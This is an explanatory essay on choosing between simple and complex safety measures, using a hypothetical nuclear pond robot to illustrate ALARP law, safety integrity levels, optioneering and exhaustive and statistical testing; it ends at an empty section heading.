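# Choosing between simple and complex safety measures

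## What simple, complex and adequate mean for a safety measure

A safety measure, or mitigation, is a change to a system meant to make harm less likely or less severe. It can be a redesign, a device, software or a written procedure. Engineers reducing a risk often have to choose between a crude measure that is easy to prove and a sophisticated one that could do more. This choice arises in nuclear plants, hospitals, aircraft and chemical works, and one of the clearest published examples concerns a hypothetical robot in a nuclear storage pond.

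### The pond robot

Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, sketched the safety argument for an autonomous robot that surveys a spent-fuel pond more than ten metres deep. The hazards include propellers splashing pond water, a breakdown that makes the robot impossible to retrieve, and a hydrogen explosion at the surface. Anderson and Dennis focused on a collision with the pond's structure or contents, and worked out two ways to prevent it.

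Method 1 is a set of cat's whiskers around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it trips a microswitch, which opens the contacts of a safety relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The mechanism can only cut the power; it can't steer the robot round the obstacle or back it away, as a more sophisticated system might. Since the robot keeps gliding for a while after the power is cut, the whiskers presumably have to reach further than its stopping distance.

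Method 2 does let the robot steer away, but it needs much more machinery. The robot navigates with an image classifier, a machine-learning program that labels camera images. In 2023, Anderson and Dennis thought it infeasible to make a safety claim for such a program, so they added an independent ultrasonic or laser-based collision sensor, which would be built from conventional hardware and software. A "1-out-of-2" voter takes a warning from either the classifier or the sensor and passes it to a separate control program. This program is made of rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. It repeatedly reads the sensors, picks a rule whose condition holds and carries out the action.

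Rules have a big advantage over machine learning here because engineers can check them exhaustively, using a technique called model checking. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes model checking as an automatic process that tests whether a property holds in every state of a formal specification. For the robot, the property might be that it never drives towards a detected obstacle. Some tools run the same kind of check on the program's actual code, but Anderson and Dennis knew of none that could also check the code's timing, and an evasive turn is useless if it comes too late. They proposed a timer that triggers a safe default if the turn does not come soon enough, and suggested the complete stop of Method 1 as that default.

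They concluded that a site could use the whiskers straight away, with reasonable certainty. They considered the rule-based system feasible in the medium term, provided someone developed the verification tools. The framework they had in mind for checking the rules was academic software that depended on the Java programming language, and they would have preferred a language and operating system made for safety-critical work. They thought the method was sound and attributed the delay to the tools.

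Anderson and Dennis also state a general rule that engineers should always prefer the "simplest, most effective mitigation". This rule combines two criteria, and the choice is easy only when one option is best on both. In the pond example, the criteria favour different options. The whiskers are plainly simpler, but the rule-based system can act before anything touches the robot, which can then continue its survey. The whiskers, as described, leave the robot against the wall with its relay open until somebody intervenes. Anderson and Dennis don't explain how to weigh simplicity against effectiveness.

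The most workable reading is probably to treat effectiveness as a requirement for every option, and simplicity as a reason for choosing among the options that meet it. That gives "the simplest adequate measure", where *adequate* means that evidence shows the measure achieves the required risk reduction. A measure that would prevent enough collisions is not adequate if nobody can show that it would. The rule-based system may well have been in that position in 2023; there was no way to tell without the tools.

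### Hazard, risk and what remains

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is Britain's nuclear regulator. Its guide for inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, defines a *hazard* as anything that could harm people, and *risk* as the combination of the likelihood of the harm and its severity. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) oversees workplace safety more generally. Its *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the example of water on a staircase, which is a hazard because you could slip on it. The risk depends on how likely you are to slip and how badly the fall would hurt you.

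Anderson and Dennis estimate that a collision involving the pond robot would result in a radiation dose below 2 millisieverts. The average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources, according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), so such a collision is a modest hazard by nuclear standards. Anderson and Dennis point out that the consequence of an accident is typically fixed, so engineers have to work on reducing its likelihood.

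*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once a measure is in place, including any new risk the measure creates. ONR expects site operators to consider this new risk, and gives the example of spurious activation, when a safety device acts although nothing is wrong. For instance, a whisker that triggers without touching anything strands a working robot in a fuel pond.

The *probability of failure on demand* (pfd) is the chance that a measure fails to act when the situation calls for it. Some made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose the robot heads for a wall ten times a year and the whiskers have a pfd of 0.01, so that they fail once in a hundred demands on average. The expected number of collisions is then

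10 demands a year × 0.01 = 0.1 collisions a year,

or one every ten years. Engineers rarely know the true pfd, though. What they can use in an argument is the *claimable* pfd, the lowest figure that the available evidence supports, and it may be far higher than the true one. For required reliability, standards use four bands called safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (the lowest) to SIL 4.

A measure with a very low pfd may still address only some hazardous situations. The share it can address is its *coverage*. For example, cutting power to the propellers does not stop a robot from drifting, however reliably the relay opens.

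A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Anderson and Dennis warn that an analysis of a robot's behaviour is not sufficient if it leaves out the specific task and location, so the same whiskers on the same robot would need a new assessment in another pond.

### How low is low enough in British law

Much of British safety law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable" rather than to a set figure. Engineers call the result ALARP, *as low as reasonably practicable*. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board, in which the court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. An employer may refuse a measure only if the sacrifice far outweighs the risk the measure would remove, a test known as *gross disproportion*.

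This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which rejects any measure that costs more than it is worth. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Nobody has fixed the ratio of cost to benefit at which a measure becomes grossly disproportionate, but John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested some multipliers at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, and ONR still cites them. For risks to workers, Locke thought the cost could be up to three times the benefit before it became grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the multiplier was about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was higher.

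The definition may soon change for nuclear sites. In March 2026 the UK government noted that the law does not define "grossly disproportionate" and promised to define it in legislation for the nuclear industry, aiming to finish by the end of the year. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported at the end of September that some of the wider reform programme's clarifications, including ones on risk definitions, were more than 90 days late. ONR is also revising its safety assessment principles and expected to publish the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

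Operators can often skip the weighing by following *relevant good practice*, which means the controls that typically make a risk ALARP in similar circumstances. "Good" here means good enough, and ONR states that best practice goes beyond what the law requires. Relevant good practice has no legal force of its own, so an operator may do something else, but should expect to show that the alternative controls the risk at least as well. Relevant good practice is only a starting point for anything novel, and an autonomous robot in a fuel pond is novel enough that an operator would probably have to argue much of the case from first principles.

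### Complex in what sense

Simplicity appears in none of these definitions, and engineers use the word for at least three different things.

A measure can be simple because the problem it solves is simple. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012), in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, define *problem complexity* as the inherent complexity of the simplest version of a system that is still complete and accurate. They conjecture that good design cannot make the finished system less complex than that, and call this the conservation of complexity. If so, a simpler system has to solve a smaller problem, with fewer features, fewer inputs and outputs, looser timing or fewer links to other systems. The whiskers make many of these reductions by replacing "find a safe route through the pond" with "stop on contact", which has one kind of input and one output. The robot still has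 to navigate, but the argument about collisions no longer depends on how well it does so.

Designers of real reactors use the same approach. Canadian regulations require nuclear power stations to separate their safety systems completely from the systems that run the plant. Wassyng and colleagues report that the safety software at the Darlington station had tens of thousands of lines of code, while the control software had hundreds of thousands.

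A measure can also be simple in how engineers build it. Wassyng and colleagues write about *programming complexity*, but *implementation complexity* is a better name because the idea also applies to hardware. A poor design can make this complexity far greater than the problem requires, and it can be easy to overlook. The robot's collision rules are compact and readable, but they run on top of a programming language and a framework, alongside a voter, a timer and a sensor with its own software, and the safety argument has to cover all of these. Designers have some control over implementation complexity. Luckcuck and colleagues compare choosing how to implement autonomy to choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system, where ease of verification should be a key factor.

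Complexity can also lie outside the measure, in its interactions with people and other systems. In *Safer Complex Systems*, McDermid, Burton and colleagues (2021) argue that a system is complex when its parts act on one another and on their surroundings to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the parts alone. Neither size nor the number of parts makes it complex. Their smallest example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules and form surprisingly elaborate patterns. A larger example is the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, whose accidents they regard as a failure of the whole system, including the pilots. They contrast these accidents with a tyre bursting on landing because a badly made brake has seized, which is an ordinary component failure.

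This seems to contradict Wassyng and colleagues, who use lines of code as their measure, but the conflict is probably minor. They admit that nobody knows how to measure problem or programming complexity effectively, and they use size only as a rough sign of how hard software will be to analyse. They also accept that splitting a program into modules makes each module simpler but can move complexity into the interactions between them.

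The whiskers show that a simple device can be troublesome in use. Anderson and Dennis warn that if the whiskers trip too often, their components will wear out and the operator may start to ignore them or switch them off. Even this crude device therefore depends on the robot's ordinary navigation being good enough that the whiskers rarely trip. A written procedure is a more extreme case. An instruction to halt the robot whenever it comes within two metres of a wall has no parts that can break, but its success depends on how alert the supervisor is, what the camera shows and how far behind schedule the survey is. The rule-based system, by contrast, is intricate inside but requires little of the people around it.

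A simple safety measure can be expensive. A thick concrete wall is about as simple as a measure gets, and it can cost far more than a copy of very complicated software. Simple is also different from *passive*, which describes a measure that works without power, moving parts or a command. The wall is passive, but the whiskers are not, because a switch has to move and a relay has to open. Simple is different from *inherently safer* too. An inherently safer design removes or shrinks the hazard itself, as when a plant switches to a hydraulic fluid that does not burn. A pond robot too light and slow to damage anything would be inherently safer than one with whiskers, but it might be complicated to design.

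ONR asks operators to prioritize inherently safer designs and passive features when they rank their options, but it doesn't ask them to prioritize simplicity. Its guide mentions simple options only as something an operator can sometimes install quickly to reduce risk early, before putting in the more complete measures.

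## Setting the required risk reduction and listing the options

Whether the cat's whiskers are adequate for the pond robot depends on how rare harmful collisions have to be. A site needs to settle that before comparing the whiskers with other options. Otherwise, a team that already likes the whiskers, and thinks they will fail about once in fifty demands, will tend to conclude that once in fifty is good enough.

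ONR puts the two jobs in this order in its guidance on *optioneering*, the documented process of listing, comparing and selecting among options. In its nine-step outline, identifying requirements and constraints is step 4, and identifying options is step 5. A team that rejects every option goes back to step 4. That makes sense if a constraint caused the problem, such as a demand that the survey finish in a single day, but a team under pressure might relax the safety target instead.

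The wording of the requirement also affects which options designers consider. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is a draft new edition of the principles that inspectors use to judge safety cases. Under it, designers should first identify the *safety functions* a facility needs, and only then the measures that deliver them. For example, designers could meet the function "prevent harmful collisions" by padding the robot or keeping it out of the pond. Wording the requirement as "detect obstacles within two metres" rules out both options and commits the designer to some kind of sensor.

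### From a tolerable frequency to a required pfd

Once a site has decided how often it can tolerate the harm, the required reliability follows by division:

required pfd = tolerable frequency of harm ÷ frequency of demands

Take some invented figures. After some work on its navigation, the robot heads for the pond's structure twice a year, rather than ten times as in the earlier example. The site has decided to tolerate 0.01 harmful collisions a year, or one in a hundred years. Then

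0.01 a year ÷ 2 a year = 0.005,

so the measure may fail at most once in 200 demands. With ten demands a year, the same target would have required a pfd of 0.001, or one failure in 1,000. Better navigation has made the safety measure's job five times easier, though the site now needs evidence that the robot really does head for the structure only twice a year.

The formula assumes that every demand the measure misses ends in harm. If the site could show that only one collision in five did any damage, harmful demands would fall from 2 a year to 0.4, and the required pfd could be relaxed to 0.025.

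A team can also ease the requirement, less honestly, by splitting the demands into small groups. Suppose it treats twenty stretches of wall as separate hazards, each with 0.1 demands a year, and applies the target of 0.01 to each. The required pfd now appears to be 0.1, but the whole pond would have 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2 collisions a year, which is twenty times the target. ONR warns operators not to subdivide similar faults to evade requirements.

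Engineers often express the required pfd as a safety integrity level. IEC 61508, the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, sets these bands for functions that act only occasionally:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Average demands per failure |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
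| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The example's pfd of 0.005 lies in the SIL 2 band, but specifying SIL 2 alone is not enough. A device with a pfd of 0.009 is also in SIL 2 and would allow 0.018 collisions a year, nearly twice the target. Under IEC 61508, this table applies only to functions that face no more than one demand a year, and functions with more frequent demands are rated by their dangerous failures per hour. Two demands a year is just above that limit, so a real assessment would probably use the hourly table and might arrive at a different level. The example uses pfd because the arithmetic is easier to follow.

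### How much risk is tolerable

Engineering alone can't determine the tolerable frequency. British regulators sort risks into three regions. *Unacceptable* risks are those most people would not put up with for long, even in return for some benefit. *Broadly acceptable* risks are comparable to crossing the road or taking a train. *Tolerable* risks fall between these two, and people live with them for the benefits they bring.

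ONR's draft sets the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable for both groups.

ONR expresses these boundaries as pairs of yearly frequencies for particular kinds of accident. The upper frequency is the *basic safety level* and the lower is the *regulatory focus level*. For a single accident that would give someone on the site a dose of 2 to 20 millisieverts, the levels are 0.1 and 0.001 a year. For a dose above 2,000 millisieverts, they are a thousand times lower. The invented target of one collision in a hundred years, or 0.01 a year, would fall between the two levels for the milder accident.

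In its October 2025 guide, ONR still called the lower number a "basic safety objective" and wanted new facilities to aim for it where reasonably practicable. ONR (2026) dropped that name in the consultation, and its draft principles state that the new levels "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". They mark the point below which inspectors stop seeking improvements, provided the risk estimate is credible. ONR does expect installations to meet the basic safety level. Neither level has legal status, and ONR leaves operators to choose their own design criteria.

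Reaching either level does not satisfy the legal duty. A risk can be broadly acceptable but not ALARP because a cheap improvement is still available. A risk can also be unacceptable even though it is ALARP, because nothing more is reasonably practicable, and ONR may then consider shutting the facility down. For a British site, a required pfd of 0.005 is therefore only a minimum standard, and the site must do better if it can, unless the extra cost would be grossly disproportionate.

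### When the analysis calls for nothing new

Sometimes the existing design is already good enough. If the robot headed for the structure only once in 200 years, the demand frequency would be 0.005 a year and the required pfd would be 0.01 ÷ 0.005 = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so any result of 1 or more means that the site meets its target without a safety measure.

Low severity can have a similar effect. ONR lets operators leave some faults out of *design basis analysis*, the deliberately cautious analysis that tests whether a plant's safety measures can cope with a defined set of faults. The exclusions include faults within the facility that happen less than about once in 100,000 years, and faults whose consequences would stay within the relevant basic safety level even with no protection. For frequent faults, that level is 20 millisieverts for someone on the site and 1 millisievert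 for someone outside it.

Anderson and Dennis put the dose from a pond collision below 2 millisieverts. If only people on the site could receive that dose, the operator could leave the collision out of the design basis analysis, so it would not need whiskers to pass that analysis. The operator would still have to show that the risk was ALARP by other means, such as following good engineering practice. Whiskers are probably cheap enough that the operator would struggle to justify refusing them on cost alone.

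### Where to look for options

If there is a gap to close, the team lists its options. Most industries search in roughly the same order, beginning with the hazard itself. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, deserves much of the credit for that. In 1974 an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people. The plant held a large stock of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, partly because each pass through the reactors converted only a small share of it. Kletz asked why a plant needed to hold so much, and published his answer in 1978 as *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. The approach became known as *inherently safer design*. Its main methods are to use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that less can go wrong.

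*Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design* (Stephens and Round, 2017) compares several later versions of this order. A 1996 version by Mansfield and colleagues puts simplification third of seven steps, after eliminating the hazard and reducing its severity but before separating people from the hazard, passive safeguards, active safeguards and procedures. Simplification here means making the hazardous event less likely, so it applies to the whole plant and not just to its safety devices. ONR has a separate principle that the design of safety systems should avoid complexity.

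ONR's order runs from eliminating a hazard, through reducing it, to four kinds of control. Applied to the pond robot, with some invented options alongside those of Anderson and Dennis, it might produce this list:

| Step | Options for the pond robot |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Survey with fixed cameras and keep the robot out of the water |
| Reduce the hazard | Use a lighter, slower robot |
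| Passive measure | Fit a foam bumper, or a tether too short to reach the fuel |
| Automatic measure | Fit the whiskers, or install the rule-based system |
| Manually started measure | Give the supervisor a stop button |
| Administrative measure | Instruct the supervisor to keep the robot two metres from the walls |

ONR prefers passive measures to active ones, and automatic measures to manual ones, because it expects them to be generally more reliable. Choosing a measure near the top of this order doesn't rule out those further down, and a site might well use both the bumper and the stop button.

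Anderson and Dennis's two methods, the whiskers and the rule-based system, are both automatic, so the order does not settle the choice between them. It does put a foam bumper ahead of both, which is a good reason to list all the options before comparing two of them. Stephens and Round also found that, in many real design decisions, they could not tell which option was inherently safer because the options belonged to the same step or combined several steps.

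Some other industries use shorter versions. ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, has three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and other protective measures, then information for users. ISO 14971, for medical devices, follows the same pattern, but its second step also covers protective measures in the manufacturing process, and its third can include training. Both group together measures that ONR's order separates. ISO 12100, for example, puts a fixed fence in the same step as a light beam that stops the machine when someone crosses it.

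Article 9(5) of the European Union's AI Act applies the pattern to software. Providers of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". They must then control the risks they can't eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that deploy the system. Technical feasibility doesn't depend on cost, so on its face this test is more demanding than the British "reasonably practicable". As passed in 2024, the act applied the duty to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Anyone relying on the duty should check which date now applies.

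### What lists tend to leave out

ONR expects operators to consider partial options and combinations as well as complete solutions. For the robot, a partial option might be whiskers at the front only, since it mostly travels forwards. A combination might be whiskers plus a speed limit, which would shorten the distance the robot glides after the power is cut. The list should also include doing nothing, as the baseline. In the invented example, doing nothing means two harmful collisions a year, and every other option has to improve on that after allowing for any risk it adds.

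Removing something is probably the easiest option to overlook. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (*Nature*, 2021), Adams, Converse and colleagues gave 197 people a Lego structure whose roof rested on a single brick at one corner. Each person had to alter it so that the roof could hold a heavy masonry brick. They earned a dollar if they succeeded, minus ten cents for every piece they added. The best solution was to remove the single brick and let the roof sit flat on the layer below, which cost nothing. Only 41% of people did this, compared with 61% when the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free.

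In other experiments, participants had to make a pattern on a grid symmetrical. They were more likely to miss the solution of deleting squares if they had no practice attempts or had to do a second task at the same time. Adams and colleagues also reviewed suggestions for improvement sent to a new university president and found that about 11% involved removing something.

The jump from 41% to 61% is the most useful result here because it suggests that many people had never considered removal, rather than considering and rejecting it. Building with Lego is very different from working in a fuel pond, and engineers trained in Kletz's methods might do better. But it would be easy to add a line to the form asking what the team could take away. For the robot, that might be a sampling arm that sticks out and catches on things, or disused pipework in the pond. It might even be an alarm that goes off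 so often that everyone ignores it, although the team should first find out why somebody installed it.

The team also loses good options when it looks for them too late. A full risk analysis needs a fairly complete design, and by then the design may have ruled out the inherently safer choices. Stephens and Round tried to avoid this on an early-stage oil and gas project at the engineering contractor Amec Foster Wheeler. All the project's engineers, not just the safety team, were asked to consider safer options whenever they made a design decision.

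One such decision was which fluid should carry waste heat from power generation to the rest of the plant. The candidates included steam, pressurised water, several oils, silicone fluids and glycols, and the engineers compared them on pressure, leakage, corrosion, toxicity and flammability. The usual assessment would have come after this choice, and Stephens and Round thought it would probably have focused on the larger fire and explosion risks elsewhere.

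Engineers outside the safety team raised about 70% of the safety-related decisions, and only 11% of the decisions needed detailed assessment. Wherever Stephens and Round could identify an inherently safest option, the project had adopted it. These results are encouraging, but they had only two other projects for comparison. Both were at a later stage of design, when inherently safer options are harder to adopt, so the new procedure may explain only part of the difference.

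### A disputed duty to look for safer alternatives

British operators have to look for safer options because otherwise they could hardly show that a risk was ALARP. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a similar duty for chemical plants in January 2017, repealed it in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in March 2024.

The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer alternatives for their more hazardous processes. Some of them, including plants close to one another and plants that have had a recent accident, must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. They must then put in place at least one inherently safer or passive measure, or a combination of active measures and procedures that reduces risk at least as much. The deadline is May 2027. Some states and industry groups challenged the rule in court,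 according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, a commentary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

In February 2026 the EPA proposed changing its rules again. *EPA proposes rollback of chemical accident prevention rules*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, lists the practicability assessment and the duty to implement safer measures among the requirements the proposal would remove for existing plants. The agency wants to remove burdens where it has no specific data showing that the rules reduce accidental releases, and it expects all the changes together to save roughly $235 million to $242 million a year. The proposal was not yet final on 24 September, when Earthjustice was still urging the agency to drop it in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*. The 2024 rule and its deadline still apply until the EPA finalises a change.

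Opponents argue mainly from the accident record. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Administration Weakens Safeguards, Putting Millions of People at Risk* (2026) objected that serious incidents were still causing preventable injuries and deaths. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, counts more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at facilities under the programme since 2004. These figures can't show how many of the incidents an analysis of safer alternatives would have prevented.

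The EPA's lack of data is weak evidence too. The agency repealed the first version of the duty before plants had to comply, and the deadline for the second has not arrived, so no one has been able to observe the effects of a federal duty. New Jersey and Contra Costa County in California have required similar analyses for years, and their accident records would be a better source of evidence.

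## Comparing how well each option can be verified

Once a site has a required pfd and a list of options, its engineers have to work out what they could prove about each option. Two measures may work equally well in practice and still support very different claims, because engineers can examine one far more thoroughly than the other.

Purely physical measures are often the easiest to verify. An engineer who drives a trolley into a foam bumper at full speed and finds no damage can be fairly confident about half speed too, because the forces change smoothly with speed. Software doesn't allow this inference, since a program that handles sensor readings of 5 and 7 correctly may fail at 6 because somebody mistyped one condition. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) identifies this discontinuity as the main difference between computers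 and conventional electrical and mechanical systems. The discontinuity limits what a successful test can show about future behaviour and makes the effect of any change harder to predict.

### Testing every case

One way to avoid gaps between tests is to test every possible case. This provides the strongest evidence available for a digital device, and two American regulators use it to decide which devices qualify for lighter requirements.

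The aviation industry's standard for electronic hardware, DO-254, divides devices into simple and complex ones. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) explains how to apply this distinction to custom chips. A chip is simple only if a comprehensive combination of tests and analyses can ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior". The manufacturer judges this by how many functions, interfaces, clocks and internal states the chip has, and by how independent its parts are. Any other chip is complex, and a device made entirely of simple parts may be complex too. A simple chip needs much less paperwork, but the manufacturer still has to verify all its functions.

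The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) gives examples of simple and complex bought-in chips. One microcontroller is simple, even though it has several functional parts, because each part exchanges data only with the processor. Another is complex because its parts also interact with one another and the user can reconfigure the paths between them while the chip is running.

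The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants complete tests for a different reason. It is concerned about *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several measures at once. Four identical digital channels protect a reactor well against a burnt-out component, but any design error in one of them is in all four. Under guidance known as BTP 7-19, an applicant need not consider such failures further if testing shows that the design contains no remaining errors. The NRC (2024) expects this testing to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every transition between operating modes. The applicant must also decide beforehand what the correct outputs are, and test a system that accurately represents the one it will install.

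The guidance also calls for testing every combination of analogue inputs over their whole range. This is impossible because a voltage can take infinitely many values. A tester would have to choose small steps and argue that nothing unexpected happens between them, which again assumes smoothness.

Digital inputs can at least be counted, but their number grows very fast. The following figures are for invented devices tested 1,000 times a second. A 16-bit reading can take 65,536 different values.

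| What the output depends on | Cases to test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight on-off switches | 2⁸ = 256 | 0.3 seconds |
| One 16-bit reading | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 66 seconds |
| Two 16-bit readings | 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion | 50 days |
| The last four readings from one 16-bit sensor | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 million years |

The devices in the second and last rows each have only one sensor, but the last is untestable because it has a memory, which a designer might add just to smooth a noisy signal. The pond robot's whiskers probably belong in the first row, since they need only a few switches and no memory beyond the relay.

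Real control software is harder to test exhaustively. *Specification of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study* (Elks, Deloglos and colleagues, 2018) considers a single decision in a program that depends on 36 true-or-false conditions, which it describes as not uncommon. Testing all 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion, would take 2.2 years at 1,000 a second. The paper also considers a program with two operating modes and six 16-bit variables, which has 2 × (2¹⁶)⁶ = 2⁹⁷ possible states, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹. (Its printed total is some thirty times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Visiting each state once would take about five trillion years even at a billion tests a second, and the NRC also wants sequences of states tested.

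Engineers can reduce the number of tests by arguing that many cases are equivalent. One popular method, combinatorial testing, covers every combination of a few inputs at a time instead of every combination of all of them. For ten on-off switches, six well-chosen tests cover every setting of every pair, compared with 1,024 tests for all combinations. The six tests could miss a fault that appears only when three switches are in particular positions, so the tester needs a reason to think such faults are rare.

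In *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study*, Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) tried the method on part of the software in a digital pressure sensor. Some tests of a filtering function failed, returning infinity or "not a number". The researchers thought the method had strong potential for nuclear equipment, but it provides much weaker evidence than complete testing because it relies on an argument about which cases matter.

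### Knowing how the hardware fails

Complete testing shows that a device's design is right, but the device can still wear out. An engineer also needs to know how often its contacts will corrode or its relay will stick, and what happens when they do.

IEC 61508, the international standard behind the SIL bands, sorts hardware on this basis. An element is *type A* if engineers know all the ways its components can fail, can fully determine how the element will behave when they fail, and have dependable data on how often they fail. Otherwise, it is *type B*. Relays and microswitches are usually type A, and anything that contains a microprocessor is usually type B.

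The standard then limits the SIL that each type can support. The limit depends partly on the *safe failure fraction*:

safe failure fraction = (safe failures + dangerous failures that the device's own diagnostics detect) ÷ all failures

It also depends on how many faults the arrangement can tolerate. A single device tolerates none. Two devices tolerate one fault if either can do the job alone. The highest permitted levels are:

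| Safe failure fraction | Type A, no faults tolerated | Type A, one fault | Type A, two faults | Type B, no faults tolerated | Type B, one fault | Type B, two faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
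| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose a site needs SIL 2 from a single device. A type A device qualifies with a safe failure fraction of 60%, so up to 40 of every 100 failures can be dangerous and undetected. A type B device needs 90%, which allows only 10. Its designer must either add diagnostics that detect most of the other 30 or install a second device. Below 99%, a type B element ranks one level lower than a type A element with the same figures, except where the type A element has reached the maximum of SIL 4.

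The safe failure fraction is an odd measure because a designer can improve it by making the device worse. A device with 50 dangerous undetected failures and 50 safe ones has a fraction of 50%. A change that causes 100 extra false alarms would raise the fraction to 75% without removing any dangerous failures. The standard partly guards against this by also requiring the device to meet its target pfd, and the 2010 edition offers an alternative to the table for designers with good failure data from the field. The principle behind the two types still seems sound. If engineers don't know all the ways a device can fail, they can't rely as much on its calculated failure rate.

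The table also covers only hardware. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), explains why software needs separate treatment. Simple hardware mostly fails at random, so a spare is unlikely to fail at the same moment. Software fails when particular inputs trigger a fault in its code, and a second copy may well receive the same inputs. The designer of a programmable device therefore has to satisfy the stricter half of the table and make a separate case for the program.

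### Counting successful demands

If engineers can't test every case, they can test a random sample and use statistics to work out what probability of failure on demand (pfd) they can claim. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) highly recommends this *statistical testing* for computer-based safety systems.

Suppose a measure has a pfd of p. It succeeds on any one demand with probability 1 − p, so it succeeds on n independent demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor measure might get through a short test by luck. To guard against this, the tester chooses n so that a measure with a pfd of p or worse would have only a small chance of passing. For 99% confidence, that chance must be 1% or less. In general,

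(1 − pfd)ⁿ ≤ 1 − confidence.

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − pfd), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − pfd).

The number of demands needed, with no failures, is then:

| Claimed pfd | 50% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
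| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR expects 95% to 99% confidence when an operator justifies a safety system. It accepts 50% for the plant-wide risk models known as probabilistic safety analyses, which use best estimates. At 99% confidence, the number of tests needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the claimed probability of failure on demand, so claiming a probability ten times lower requires ten times as many tests.

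In the previous section's example, the robot's safety measure needed a pfd of 0.005. By the formula, showing this at 99% confidence takes 919 demands without a failure. At two demands a year, collecting them in normal service would take 460 years, so almost all the demands have to be artificial.

Artificial demands count as evidence only if they resemble real ones. ONR expects testers to choose them at random, in proportion to how often each kind occurs in service. Each test must start with the system in the same state, so one result can't influence the next. Testers also need an *oracle*, a reliable way to tell whether each response was right, and ONR warns that building one can be hard. The method doesn't work for systems that run continuously instead of waiting for a demand.

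When a program fails during testing, the developer has to fix the fault and retest. The repaired program is a new program, so the earlier successes no longer count for much. A tester who has completed 40,000 demands when the first failure appears may have to start again.

The formula doesn't take complexity into account, so 4,603 demands without a failure support the same claim for a relay as for a neural network. Simplicity makes the formula's conditions easier to meet. A tester can press a switch thousands of times, resetting it each time, and see at once whether the power went off. For a program that recognises obstacles in camera images, someone would have to assemble thousands of images that represent the murk, lighting and clutter of the real pond, and label them correctly. If the water later became cloudier, the result might no longer apply. ONR similarly advises designers to limit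 how much past data a safety program's output depends on, partly to make statistical testing feasible.

Written procedures are hard to verify by the same arithmetic. To claim a pfd of 0.1 for a supervisor with a stop button at 99% confidence, a site would need 44 successful drills in a row. The drills would also have to be independent and realistic, but a supervisor who has just done ten drills is probably much more alert than one who has watched an uneventful survey for three hours.

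### Where reliability claims run out

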